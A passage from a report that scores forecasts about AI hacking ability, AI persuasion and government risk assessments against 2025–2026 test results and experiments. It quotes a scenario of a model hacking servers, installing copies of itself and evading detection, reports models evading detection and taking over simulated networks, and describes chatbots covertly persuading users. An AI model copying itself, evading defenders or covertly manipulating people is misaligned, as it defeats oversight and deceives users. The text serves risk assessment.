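| *AI 2027*: a model might "hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, evade detection" | April 2025 | January 2027 | Test score | Some of these abilities shown, but not the whole sequence | Too slow if Mythos Preview counts; strictly, open until June 2027 |
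| Graham: rivals could have similar abilities in 6 to 18 months | April 2026 | October 2026 to October 2027 | Test score | GPT-5.5 finished the same range by May 2026 | Too slow, unless "similar" means fully equal |
| Airbus Protect: "same old arms race" | May 2026 | None | None that fits | Compatible with nearly anything | Cannot be scored |
| De Zoete: "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" | December 2026, after the result | None | Test score | Models beat it the first time AISI tested them | Too slow by his own account |

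The AI Digest respondents also underestimated progress on Cybench, while Google's 2025 alert about cyberattacks erred the other way. The errors are not fully independent, because one model can account for more than one of them. Mythos Preview, for example, exceeded AISI's trend and, on the looser reading, also made *AI 2027*'s second forecast too slow.

### Why most of these forecasts were too slow

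In comments left with their forecasts, some AI Digest respondents argued that the tasks in SWE-bench, the programming test, suited models that reason step by step and that companies trained hard for them. On Cybench, respondents tended to stress how difficult the tasks looked. But the argument about SWE-bench applies almost as well to hacking, because a computer can check whether a model has retrieved the flag as easily as it can check whether a program passes its tests. A developer can therefore let a model attempt thousands of such tasks and reward the successes without paying an expert to judge each one, which gives quicker and less expensive feedback than any laboratory experiment.

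Programming skill also carries over to hacking, because an attacker has to read other people's code, find its flaws and write code to exploit them. AISI regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. Its 4.7-month doubling time for hacking was close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's data on software tasks, as one would expect if the two skills were improving together.

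These two reasons explain why progress was fast, but not fully why forecasters failed to expect it. FrontierMath answers are also easy to check, yet the median forecast for that benchmark was almost exactly right. Programming scores rose less than people expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in their scenario. Someone who predicted hacking ability from programming scores alone would therefore not have expected it to exceed forecasts.

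Persistence may explain some of the difference. A hacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, so a model that can work for hours without losing track gains more at hacking than at fixing a single fault. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept getting further into the institute's ranges as it was allowed to process more tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), up to the limit of 100 million. Newer models benefited most from the higher limits, which a forecaster looking only at short runs would have missed.

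The remaining reason concerns disclosure rather than ability. Epoch AI found that many Cybench respondents expected companies to hide high scores, but companies came to advertise them. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's perfect score on the hacking test ExploitBench beside its results in mathematics.

### Whether defenders would change the result

The main objection to this record is that tests without defenders overstate the attacker's ability. AISI raised it in April, writing that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy dealt with only part of the problem, since it had much stronger security but still no active defenders.

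The best evidence for the objection comes from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. Evasion, or avoiding detection, matters most against a watchful defender, but that score rose only from 51% to 52%. An intruder with a 52% chance of getting past each of three independent checks would stay hidden only 14% of the time. Real checks are not independent, but the example shows how a middling chance at each check can become a low chance of passing them all.

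Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI tested different systems, and Zero Energy had the setup error and some missing protections, which may explain why their results seem inconsistent. "Hardened" has no standard meaning, which matters when scoring forecasts that use the word.

Some hacking scores also fall sharply on new tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 39% on OpenAI's rebuilt version, which uses flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. The original score therefore overstated the model's ability. Still, 39% on recent flaws is not reassuring, because an attacker can choose the target.

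The objection doesn't apply to the discovery of unknown flaws. A model can study a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, where no security team is watching, and Mythos Preview found flaws in software that people actually use. The tests can also understate what models can do. AISI limits how much text a model may process on its shorter tasks and gives it fairly simple tools. GPT-5.5 failed one of the six longest tasks under that limit but solved the task on every attempt without the limit. AISI also didn't measure how much the Astra models would help a skilled human attacker, who could supply the caution the models may lack.

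The median run takes 15 hours, which currently gives a security team most of a day to notice an intruder and shut it out, provided the team is monitoring its network. In April, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack, which would test the sceptics' claim directly.

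## Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

Persuasion is harder to measure than hacking. The best-known forecast about it is from 24 October 2023, when Sam Altman predicted on X that AI would become "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reproduces the post in full. Altman's forecast is harder to score because it predicts only the order of two events and, unlike the warnings about the 2024 elections, has no deadline.

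Altman did not say whether AI would have to be more persuasive than a random stranger, a professional campaigner or the most persuasive person alive. He also did not say whether one conversation would be enough, or whether the effect had to last for months.

Two months later, OpenAI published a framework with a persuasion scale that could have settled what "superhuman" meant. The 2023 framework compared a model at Medium to an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a typical person, and a model at High to "a country-wide change agent". It described a model at Critical as able to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interest, and called this a "superhuman persuasive threat". There is no evidence that Altman had this definition in mind in October, and it is far more demanding than most people's idea of "superhuman".

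### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and rate it again. Researchers randomly assign some participants to a control group, which might chat about something non-political. If the group that heard the argument ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Many small shifts can produce this difference, so it does not mean that 8 people in 100 changed sides.

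To test whether AI is superhuman, an experiment also needs human persuaders working under the same conditions. Some experiments measure behaviour as well, such as how much money people give away, because moving a slider on a survey requires no sacrifice.

### From ordinary messages to champion debaters

Early models were roughly as persuasive as people. Anthropic found in April 2024 that arguments written by Claude 3 Opus persuaded readers about as well as those written by humans. OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium on the company's persuasion scale by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Tadepalli describes an analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI and humans equally persuasive on average, although results varied widely with the model and format.

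At first, conversation did not seem to make AI much more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes, but tailoring them to the reader or turning them into a dialogue worked little better than one generic message.

Larger studies in 2025 instead found dialogue more persuasive than static messages. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes one by AISI and others in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed politics with 19 models. The conversations moved attitudes by about 10 points on average, 41% to 52% more than static messages did. Models that included more facts were more persuasive, while personalising the argument made little difference.

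Another team tested chatbots during election campaigns. More than 2,300 Americans each talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Smithsonian magazine reported that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the 2025 studies, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point.

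That comparison is rough because it compares a shift in attitude with a shift in votes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made a fairer one. It tested seven leading models against standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people, and found that the models were more persuasive.

The first convincing test against experts came in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, human and AI persuaders argued by text for positions on British policy. The best human performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them.

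| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

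The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved by one point, which could easily be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded AI's average effect.

AI won mainly by writing more. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, whereas AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

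Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested 3,996 Americans and similarly found that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Instructing a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, so a model's effect on beliefs depends heavily on who writes its instructions.

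The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. The main objection is that the conversations were in text, which is natural for a language model, while canvassers mostly learn by talking to people, so the experiment doesn't show that AI would beat them on a doorstep.

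Most of the effect on attitudes also faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

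### Persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit and read. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examined what happens when people just use a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

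Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers vary, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, so the open conversation's effect was about eleven times as large, not 21 times. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale had a standard deviation of 28 points (an illustrative figure), an effect of 0.36 would be about 10 points, close to the effect in the large 2025 study.

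Timing may explain some of the gap. The open conversation came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's persuasive effect shrank to about a seventh of its original size. A seventh of 0.36 is about 0.05, not far above the covert result. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a chatbot cannot easily change people's politics covertly.

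Secrecy probably did not make the covert chatbot weak. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a UK experiment with 1,500 people in which some participants saw a card quoting the chatbot's real instructions, including the one to conceal its persuasive goal. The disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. Hiding the motive therefore seems to make a chatbot more persuasive, but not enough to make up for the lack of a sustained argument.

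Campaigns face the same problem of getting anyone to listen. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used AI to text voters, of whom only 1.7% replied. Even if every reply had led to the full 13-point effect from the experiments, the average shift among the voters texted would have been only about 0.2 points. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) considered both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Simon reports their estimate as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods, a saving of roughly a quarter to a half.

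Tadepalli also cites the election result. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and AI-generated advertisements differ from the conversations that persuaded people in the experiments.

### Scoring Altman's forecast

The answer depends on what "superhuman persuasion" means.

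| Meaning | Best evidence | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a typical person in a text conversation | About 13 points against 5 | Yes |
| Better than champions and professionals in a text conversation | A lead of 4 to 6 points | Yes |
| Better than experts at human length and speed | A tie with coached debaters | No |
| Better than people months later | 1.9 points against 0.4 | Yes, but the effect is tiny |
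| Better than experts face to face | None from these experiments | Unknown |
| Able to make almost anyone act against their own interest | AI won over 48% of people who had opposed a policy | No |

Altman forecast what AI would be "capable of", so modest effects in everyday use do not refute his forecast. The comparison with champions and professionals is the fairest test. Counting AI's speed in its favour is also reasonable, since no campaign would slow its chatbot down to match human persuaders.

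The order of events is harder to score. If "general intelligence" covers every mental skill, it includes persuasion, and AI cannot become superhuman at everything before it becomes superhuman at persuading people. Because the forecast was that superhuman persuasion would come "well before" superhuman general intelligence, it could then fail only if the two arrived close together.

AI was probably not yet superhuman in general by the end of 2026, despite enormous progress. OpenAI counts "a superhuman research-scientist agent" as a sign of the Critical level for self-improvement, and in November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra only High. This is one company's judgement of one model, but it suggests that the model still fell short of the best human researchers and so was not superhuman at everything.

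The follow-up dates suggest that AI was already out-persuading experts around November 2025, which makes the gap at least a year so far. That is longer than the usual margin of a quarter of the forecast period, which is about six months here. If "well before" means two years, the forecast cannot be confirmed until late 2027.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" |
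| Date | 24 October 2023 |
| Deadline | None |
| Level of evidence | Test score, from experiments with human persuaders |
| Outcome | AI beat experts in text conversations by June 2026, before it was superhuman in general |
| Verdict | Right so far, under the fairest reading |
| How it could be wrong | AI tied at human speed, and nobody has agreed how long "well before" is |

Altman deserves some credit for this forecast, because the evidence in 2023 gave little reason to single out persuasion. But AI was bound to pass experts at some skills before others, and persuasion was not clearly among the first. By April 2025, o3 had already outscored most virologists on questions in their own specialities.

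### Sceptics and other forecasters

Sceptics seldom put a date on their view either. Simon says that five years ago he would have been "pretty skeptical" that a chatbot could raise more money than experienced campaigners, but this is a recollection, not a recorded forecast. The more common sceptical claim was that AI persuades no better than ordinary campaign material. Some research supported that claim, but experiments with newer models have since made it outdated.

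Simon now thinks the difficulty of getting and holding people's attention will limit AI persuasion "for the foreseeable future". He published this view in September 2026, almost three months before the eight-week experiment gave it some support. Elon Musk was much more alarmed that October, when he predicted on X that "super persuasive super intelligences" would win over a great many people, perhaps including himself. He gave no date, and because he was describing superintelligences, he did not address whether AI will become superhuman at persuasion before it becomes superintelligent.

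| Speaker and date | Statement | Deadline | Level of evidence | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier research, before 2026 | AI is no more persuasive than standard campaign practice | None | Test score | Seven leading models beat campaign advertisements | Out of date for experiments |
| Simon, September 2026 | Attention will limit AI persuasion "for the foreseeable future" | None | Test score, from a field experiment | Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 point | Supported so far, but undated |
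| Musk, October 2026 | "Super persuasive super intelligences" will win over many people | None | None that fits | No superintelligence yet | Cannot be scored |

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

A developer's declaration could also have tested these forecasts, but OpenAI stopped rating persuasion on 15 April 2025. Its new framework stated that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", which now required a specific kind of severe harm. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle these risks through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

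OpenAI didn't specify which of its five criteria persuasion failed. The 2023 version included persuasion and set a very similar bar for severe harm (hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people), so the definition of severe harm cannot be the whole explanation. The more likely reasons are the requirements that a harm be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow change in public opinion might well fail the last requirement.

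Critics objected to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies stopped prioritising risks just as their models came closer to posing them. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people in authoritarian states. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a Research Category, its label for risks that need more study. OpenAI did give that label to nuclear and radiological weapons, which it also stopped tracking.

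An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn, arguing that persuasion is a vaguer risk than a weapon or a cyberattack and is hard to test before release. The 2026 experiments partly support this defence. Researchers can measure very precisely how persuasive a model is in a conversation, but the result is a poor guide to how the model affects public opinion once people are using it.

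OpenAI also had something to gain from the change. Under the 2023 rules, it could release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards, and its models had already reached Medium for persuasion. A High rating could therefore have delayed a product, though this doesn't prove that the company acted for that reason. Altman was still concerned about persuasion six months later, when he explained in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than a deliberate takeover.

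The removal left a gap in the record, including a void question in the AI Digest survey, that the experiments can't fill. A model that beats champion debaters by text has clearly passed the examples OpenAI gave for Medium, but nobody has compared a model with "a country-wide change agent", and OpenAI never specified how to make that comparison.

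## Government foresight reports

British intelligence analysts use the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) probability yardstick, a published scale that gives a range of percentages for words such as "likely". This lets a scorer put numbers on some government forecasts without guessing what the writer meant. The forecasts with deadlines up to early 2025 have mostly held up. The most important forecast with a later deadline, about automated hacking, underestimated what models could soon do in tests.

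### What the official words mean

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* prints the scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Many people would take "realistic possibility" to mean much less than 40%. The scale also has no entry for "could" or "has the potential to", which government reports often use. The same paper warned that by 2026 synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content", a forecast nobody can score. The paper also doesn't give separate confidence ratings, which would show how good the analysts thought their evidence was.

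A scorer should apply the scale only where the writers adopted it. In October 2023, City A.M.'s *No10* reported that experts at the Government Office for Science considered an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely". On the scale, that phrase means a 10–20% chance, which is probably far more than the experts meant.

One example is the paper's judgement that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". "Unlikely" means 25–35%, with a midpoint of 30%. The paper covered the 18 months to about April 2025. No model had completed an expert-level hacking task before that month, so the event did not happen and the outcome is 0. The squared gap between the forecast and the outcome is 0.30², or 0.09. Using either end of the range gives 0.06 or 0.12, so the scorer's choice of number matters little. If the event had happened, the squared gap would have been 0.49.

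The forecast dates from 25 October 2023, when the UK government (2023) first published the discussion paper to which the annex belongs. The web page is marked "Updated 28 April 2025", which is after the forecast's deadline, but that update only added a set of scenarios.

### The forecasts of October 2023

The government prepared its papers for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Five judgements in the paper on risks to 2025 are fairly easy to score. Each appears here as an event, with the midpoint of its stated range.

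| Event | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI progress slows | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Developers release larger, better language models | 97.5% | Yes | Under 0.01 |
| Physical supply chains still impede sophisticated AI-assisted physical attacks | 97.5% | Yes | Under 0.01 |

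The average is 0.04, far better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. But the questions were easy, and anyone who assumed that AI would keep improving and that nothing dramatic would happen within 18 months would have done at least as well.

A sixth judgement is harder to score. The paper said that generative AI would "almost certainly" enable less sophisticated attackers to carry out "previously unattainable attacks". By February 2026, criminals could buy ready-made AI tools that lowered the skill an attack required, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. That supports the judgement, though the evidence came after the deadline. Yet in November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, still thought that the tools attackers' AI agents were using gave a typical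 attacker no new capability. If a scorer marks the judgement wrong, its squared gap is 0.95, more than the other five combined, and the average of the six rises to 0.19.

The paper's forecast about weapons was too vague to score. The paper said that generative AI "can be used to assemble knowledge" about chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and that other barriers to such attacks would persist, though they had been falling. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 is consistent with the claim about barriers.

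### The NCSC's two assessments

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, estimated how much AI would help three kinds of attacker at each stage of an attack over the next two years. Novices would gain most in phishing and stealing passwords. They would gain nothing in lateral movement (moving from one computer to others on the same network), where even the most capable states would gain very little.

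That second judgement only just outlasted the two years it covered, which ended in January 2026. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had taken over one of AISI's simulated networks. Novices could not access the model, so the judgement about them had still not strictly failed.

The assessment assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". The NCSC defined transformative AI by its effect on society but did not specify what would count as a breakthrough, so it could excuse almost any underestimate by arguing that one had occurred. The headline judgement, that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, is hard to test because attacks rise and fall for many reasons, and a count of them can't show how many AI caused.

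The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented it, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. The report's most testable judgement was that attackers would still need skilled people.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" |
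| Date | 7 May 2025 |
| Deadline | The start of 2027, on the reading kindest to the NCSC |
| Stated likelihood | 25–35% |
| Level of evidence | Test score and recorded misuse |
| Outcome | Models took over simulated networks without help from April 2026. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described that November exploited familiar weaknesses |
| Verdict | Too slow on test scores, not clearly contradicted by recorded misuse |
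| How it could be wrong | "Advanced" has no definition, and the test networks had no active defenders |

OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack when they broke into Hugging Face, but no criminal group or state directed them, so the case is a poor fit for a forecast about hostile attackers.

If the tests count as the event, the forecast's squared error is 0.49, which is a bad score, but one miss is weak evidence about the analysts' judgement. They had also written that "technical surprise is likely", which on their scale means a 55–75% chance. They were honest to say so, but the warning did not help readers decide which of the other judgements to distrust.

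Other forecasts in the assessment were more accurate. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that AI's most significant effect on hacking would come from finding and exploiting software flaws. A year later, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws. The NCSC was also "almost certain" that most groups outside the most capable states would use or adapt commercial and open models, and in November 2026 it reported attackers doing so.

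### How the official tone changed in 2026

The change followed the release of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later Natalie Black of the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services, naming the model and calling it "a clear escalation in capability" (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". That month the NCSC thought attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

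In its annual review, published on 3 November, the NCSC went further, judging that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). It also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), a full assessment looking ahead to 2028, appeared the same month. In December the agency published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

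The "unlikely" and "highly likely" judgements are about different events, so both could be right. A criminal gang can use AI-powered malware while people direct every stage of the attack, so the 2028 forecast is much easier to fulfil than a forecast of a fully automated attack.

Tests overtook the May 2025 judgement after eleven months, and the next full assessment came about seven months later. Officials knew more than they had published. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's February 2026 estimate of the hacking trend was internal and that the institute works with the NCSC.

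Evidence of real attacks came later still. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had seen a surge in discovered flaws but no corresponding rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The statements may not conflict, because more attackers could be using AI without the total number of attacks rising. Still, someone scoring the forecast on 3 November would have recorded a different outcome than someone scoring it three weeks later.

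### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned an international report on the science of AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Its successive editions are most useful for tracking how the accepted view of biological risks from AI changed.

| Text | What it concluded about biological weapons | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | The RAND and OpenAI studies, which found no significant uplift |
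| First full report, January 2025 | Models had some ability to give instructions for reproducing known weapons | OpenAI's o1 |
| Update, October 2025 | AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | Precautions by Anthropic in May and OpenAI in July |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Models can give laboratory instructions and help fix failed procedures, but the effect on real risk is uncertain | Claude Opus 4.5 |

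Government foresight reports mostly summarize evidence, so they can't be scored as forecasts. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), to which 75 experts contributed, stated that the few available studies did not clearly show that AI helped people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. This was a fair summary of the studies, but it gave little idea of how well models could answer virology questions. At least one model already on the market, Gemini 1.5 Pro, later outscored most virologists on the VCT.

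*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) moved away from that position in January 2025, before the virology scores appeared. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), then used the word "soon" about an ability that Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out in their existing models. The caution was defensible, though it looks late, because the update called the evidence "limited and contested" and the laboratory trial that ended that summer turned out to show no significant uplift.

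The update also described the developers' new safeguards. The stronger international wording partly reflects Anthropic's precaution, so the two are not independent confirmations of Amodei's 2023 warning.

The interim report found no substantial evidence that AI could "automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, noted that an AI agent had placed in the top 5% of teams in a major hacking competition in 2025. Two months after that report, Mythos Preview showed much stronger hacking capabilities.

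The interim report contains one dated numerical projection. If trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times more computing power than the largest models published in 2023, and would use it 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Multiplied together, these factors give a 120-fold to 2,000-fold increase. Checking the projection requires training figures that developers seldom publish, and even if it proved correct, it would not show how dangerous the models were.

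### American reports and remaining verdicts

Two American reports are also hard to score. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report on AI and CBRN weapons warned that AI could make such attacks more accessible over time, but gave no date. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), the National Academies' 2025 report on AI and biology describes AI speeding up the design of toxins, the modification of pathogens and the creation of new biological agents. These claims concern what AI can contribute to research, without specifying when that would be enough to make a weapon.

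The table covers the main statements that do not have an entry above. Words in quotation marks are exact.

| Source and date | Statement | Likelihood | Deadline | Level of evidence | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | "More advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025" | 25–35% | Start of 2025 | Recorded misuse | No clear public case | Held |
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI gives novices no help with lateral movement | None | January 2026 | Test score | Mythos Preview managed it in April 2026 | Held, narrowly |
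| Homeland Security, 2024 | AI could make CBRN attacks more accessible | None | None | Measured uplift | Clear gains on written work, none shown in the laboratory | Cannot be scored |
| International report, May 2024 | "No strong evidence" of biological risk from current systems | None | None | Measured uplift | Matched the studies available | Supported when made, now out of date |
| National Academies, 2025 | AI can speed up the design of harmful biological agents | None | None | Developer's declaration | OpenAI's flagship below Critical in November 2026 | Cannot be scored |
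| NCSC, May 2025 | Finding and exploiting flaws will be AI's most significant effect on hacking | 80–90% | 2027 | Test score | Thousands of flaws found by one model | Right so far |
| International update, October 2025 | AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | None | None | Developer's declaration | Precautions already in place | Cannot be scored |
| NCSC, November 2026 | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | 80–90% | 2028 | Recorded misuse | Not due | Open |

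### Why official reports trail the models

Text that dozens of experts from 30 countries must agree on tends to be cautious. The interim international report acknowledges that in many cases it "does not put forward confident views". It records that some experts thought slow progress was possible, others rapid progress, and others extremely rapid progress. This record of disagreement is useful to a minister, but as a forecast it covers every outcome.

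Relying on published research adds a delay. The interim report accepted work that had not been peer reviewed, but its criteria for a good source included influence in the scientific community, which takes time to acquire. The first VCT scores, for example, came out too late to be included in either of the first two texts.

Neither explanation fits the NCSC very well, because it is a single agency with secret intelligence and it commits itself to ranges of probability. It probably had difficulty because its forecast covered such a long period. The May 2025 assessment had to remain valid for at least 20 months, while AISI had to revise its own trend within three. Shorter updates would help. The international report's organisers began issuing them in October 2025, although even the February 2026 text came too early to cover Mythos Preview.

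### Scenarios as preparation

The other October 2023 paper, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, avoided the problem by setting out several scenarios for 2030. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for the paper. It wrote in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* that the five scenarios were meant to help policymakers explore "different AI futures" and develop policies that would work across them. This is a good defence of the method, because scenarios used this way can be useful even if they don't happen.

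Scoring the scenarios as predictions would also be unfair because the office deliberately left largely benign futures out of this set. A scorer who counted each bad event as a forecast would conclude that the government had expected too much danger, when it had chosen the futures that most needed planning for.

Scenarios can still fail if events fall outside all of them or if departments never use them. The Government Office for Science says departments have used these widely. It revised them in 2026 in *AI Scenarios 2030*, whose five scenarios run from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", a range so wide that very little could fall outside it.

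The defence has a limit, because a department with one budget cannot prepare equally for five futures. It has to decide how to divide the money, which requires some view of how likely each future is. A rough probability for each would help, provided planners did not ignore everything below 50%. The NCSC's "unlikely" meant about three chances in ten, which gave organisations good reason in May 2025 to start preparing for automated attacks, unless they took the word to mean "no".

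## Predictions that came too early or did not come true

Several forecasts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, but alarmed forecasters have also been wrong. There are four possible verdicts on a warning that has not come true, and each requires different evidence.

| Verdict | What the scorer needs to find |
|---|---|
| Wrong | The deadline passed, the event did not happen, and safeguards do not explain why |
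| Right but too fast | The event happened, but later than the forecast date and its margin |
| Prevented | The ability existed, people tried to misuse it, and safeguards stopped them |
| Not yet due | The deadline or its margin has not passed |

"Prevented" needs the most evidence, because otherwise anyone whose warning failed could claim it.

### The 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. The Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) quotes the underlying report's warning that they "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies", and describes generative AI as magnifying the risk. The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts, according to IISD, a think tank. The experts rated how severe each risk was, so neither the ranking nor the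 warning gives a probability that elections would be disrupted.

The ranking also covered false information from any source, and it listed "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" separately, in 29th place over the same two years. But CNBC Africa described the top risk as "AI-derived" misinformation and disinformation. It quoted an executive at Marsh McLennan, which co-produced the report, on AI's power to influence "large populations of voters in a way that we haven't seen before".

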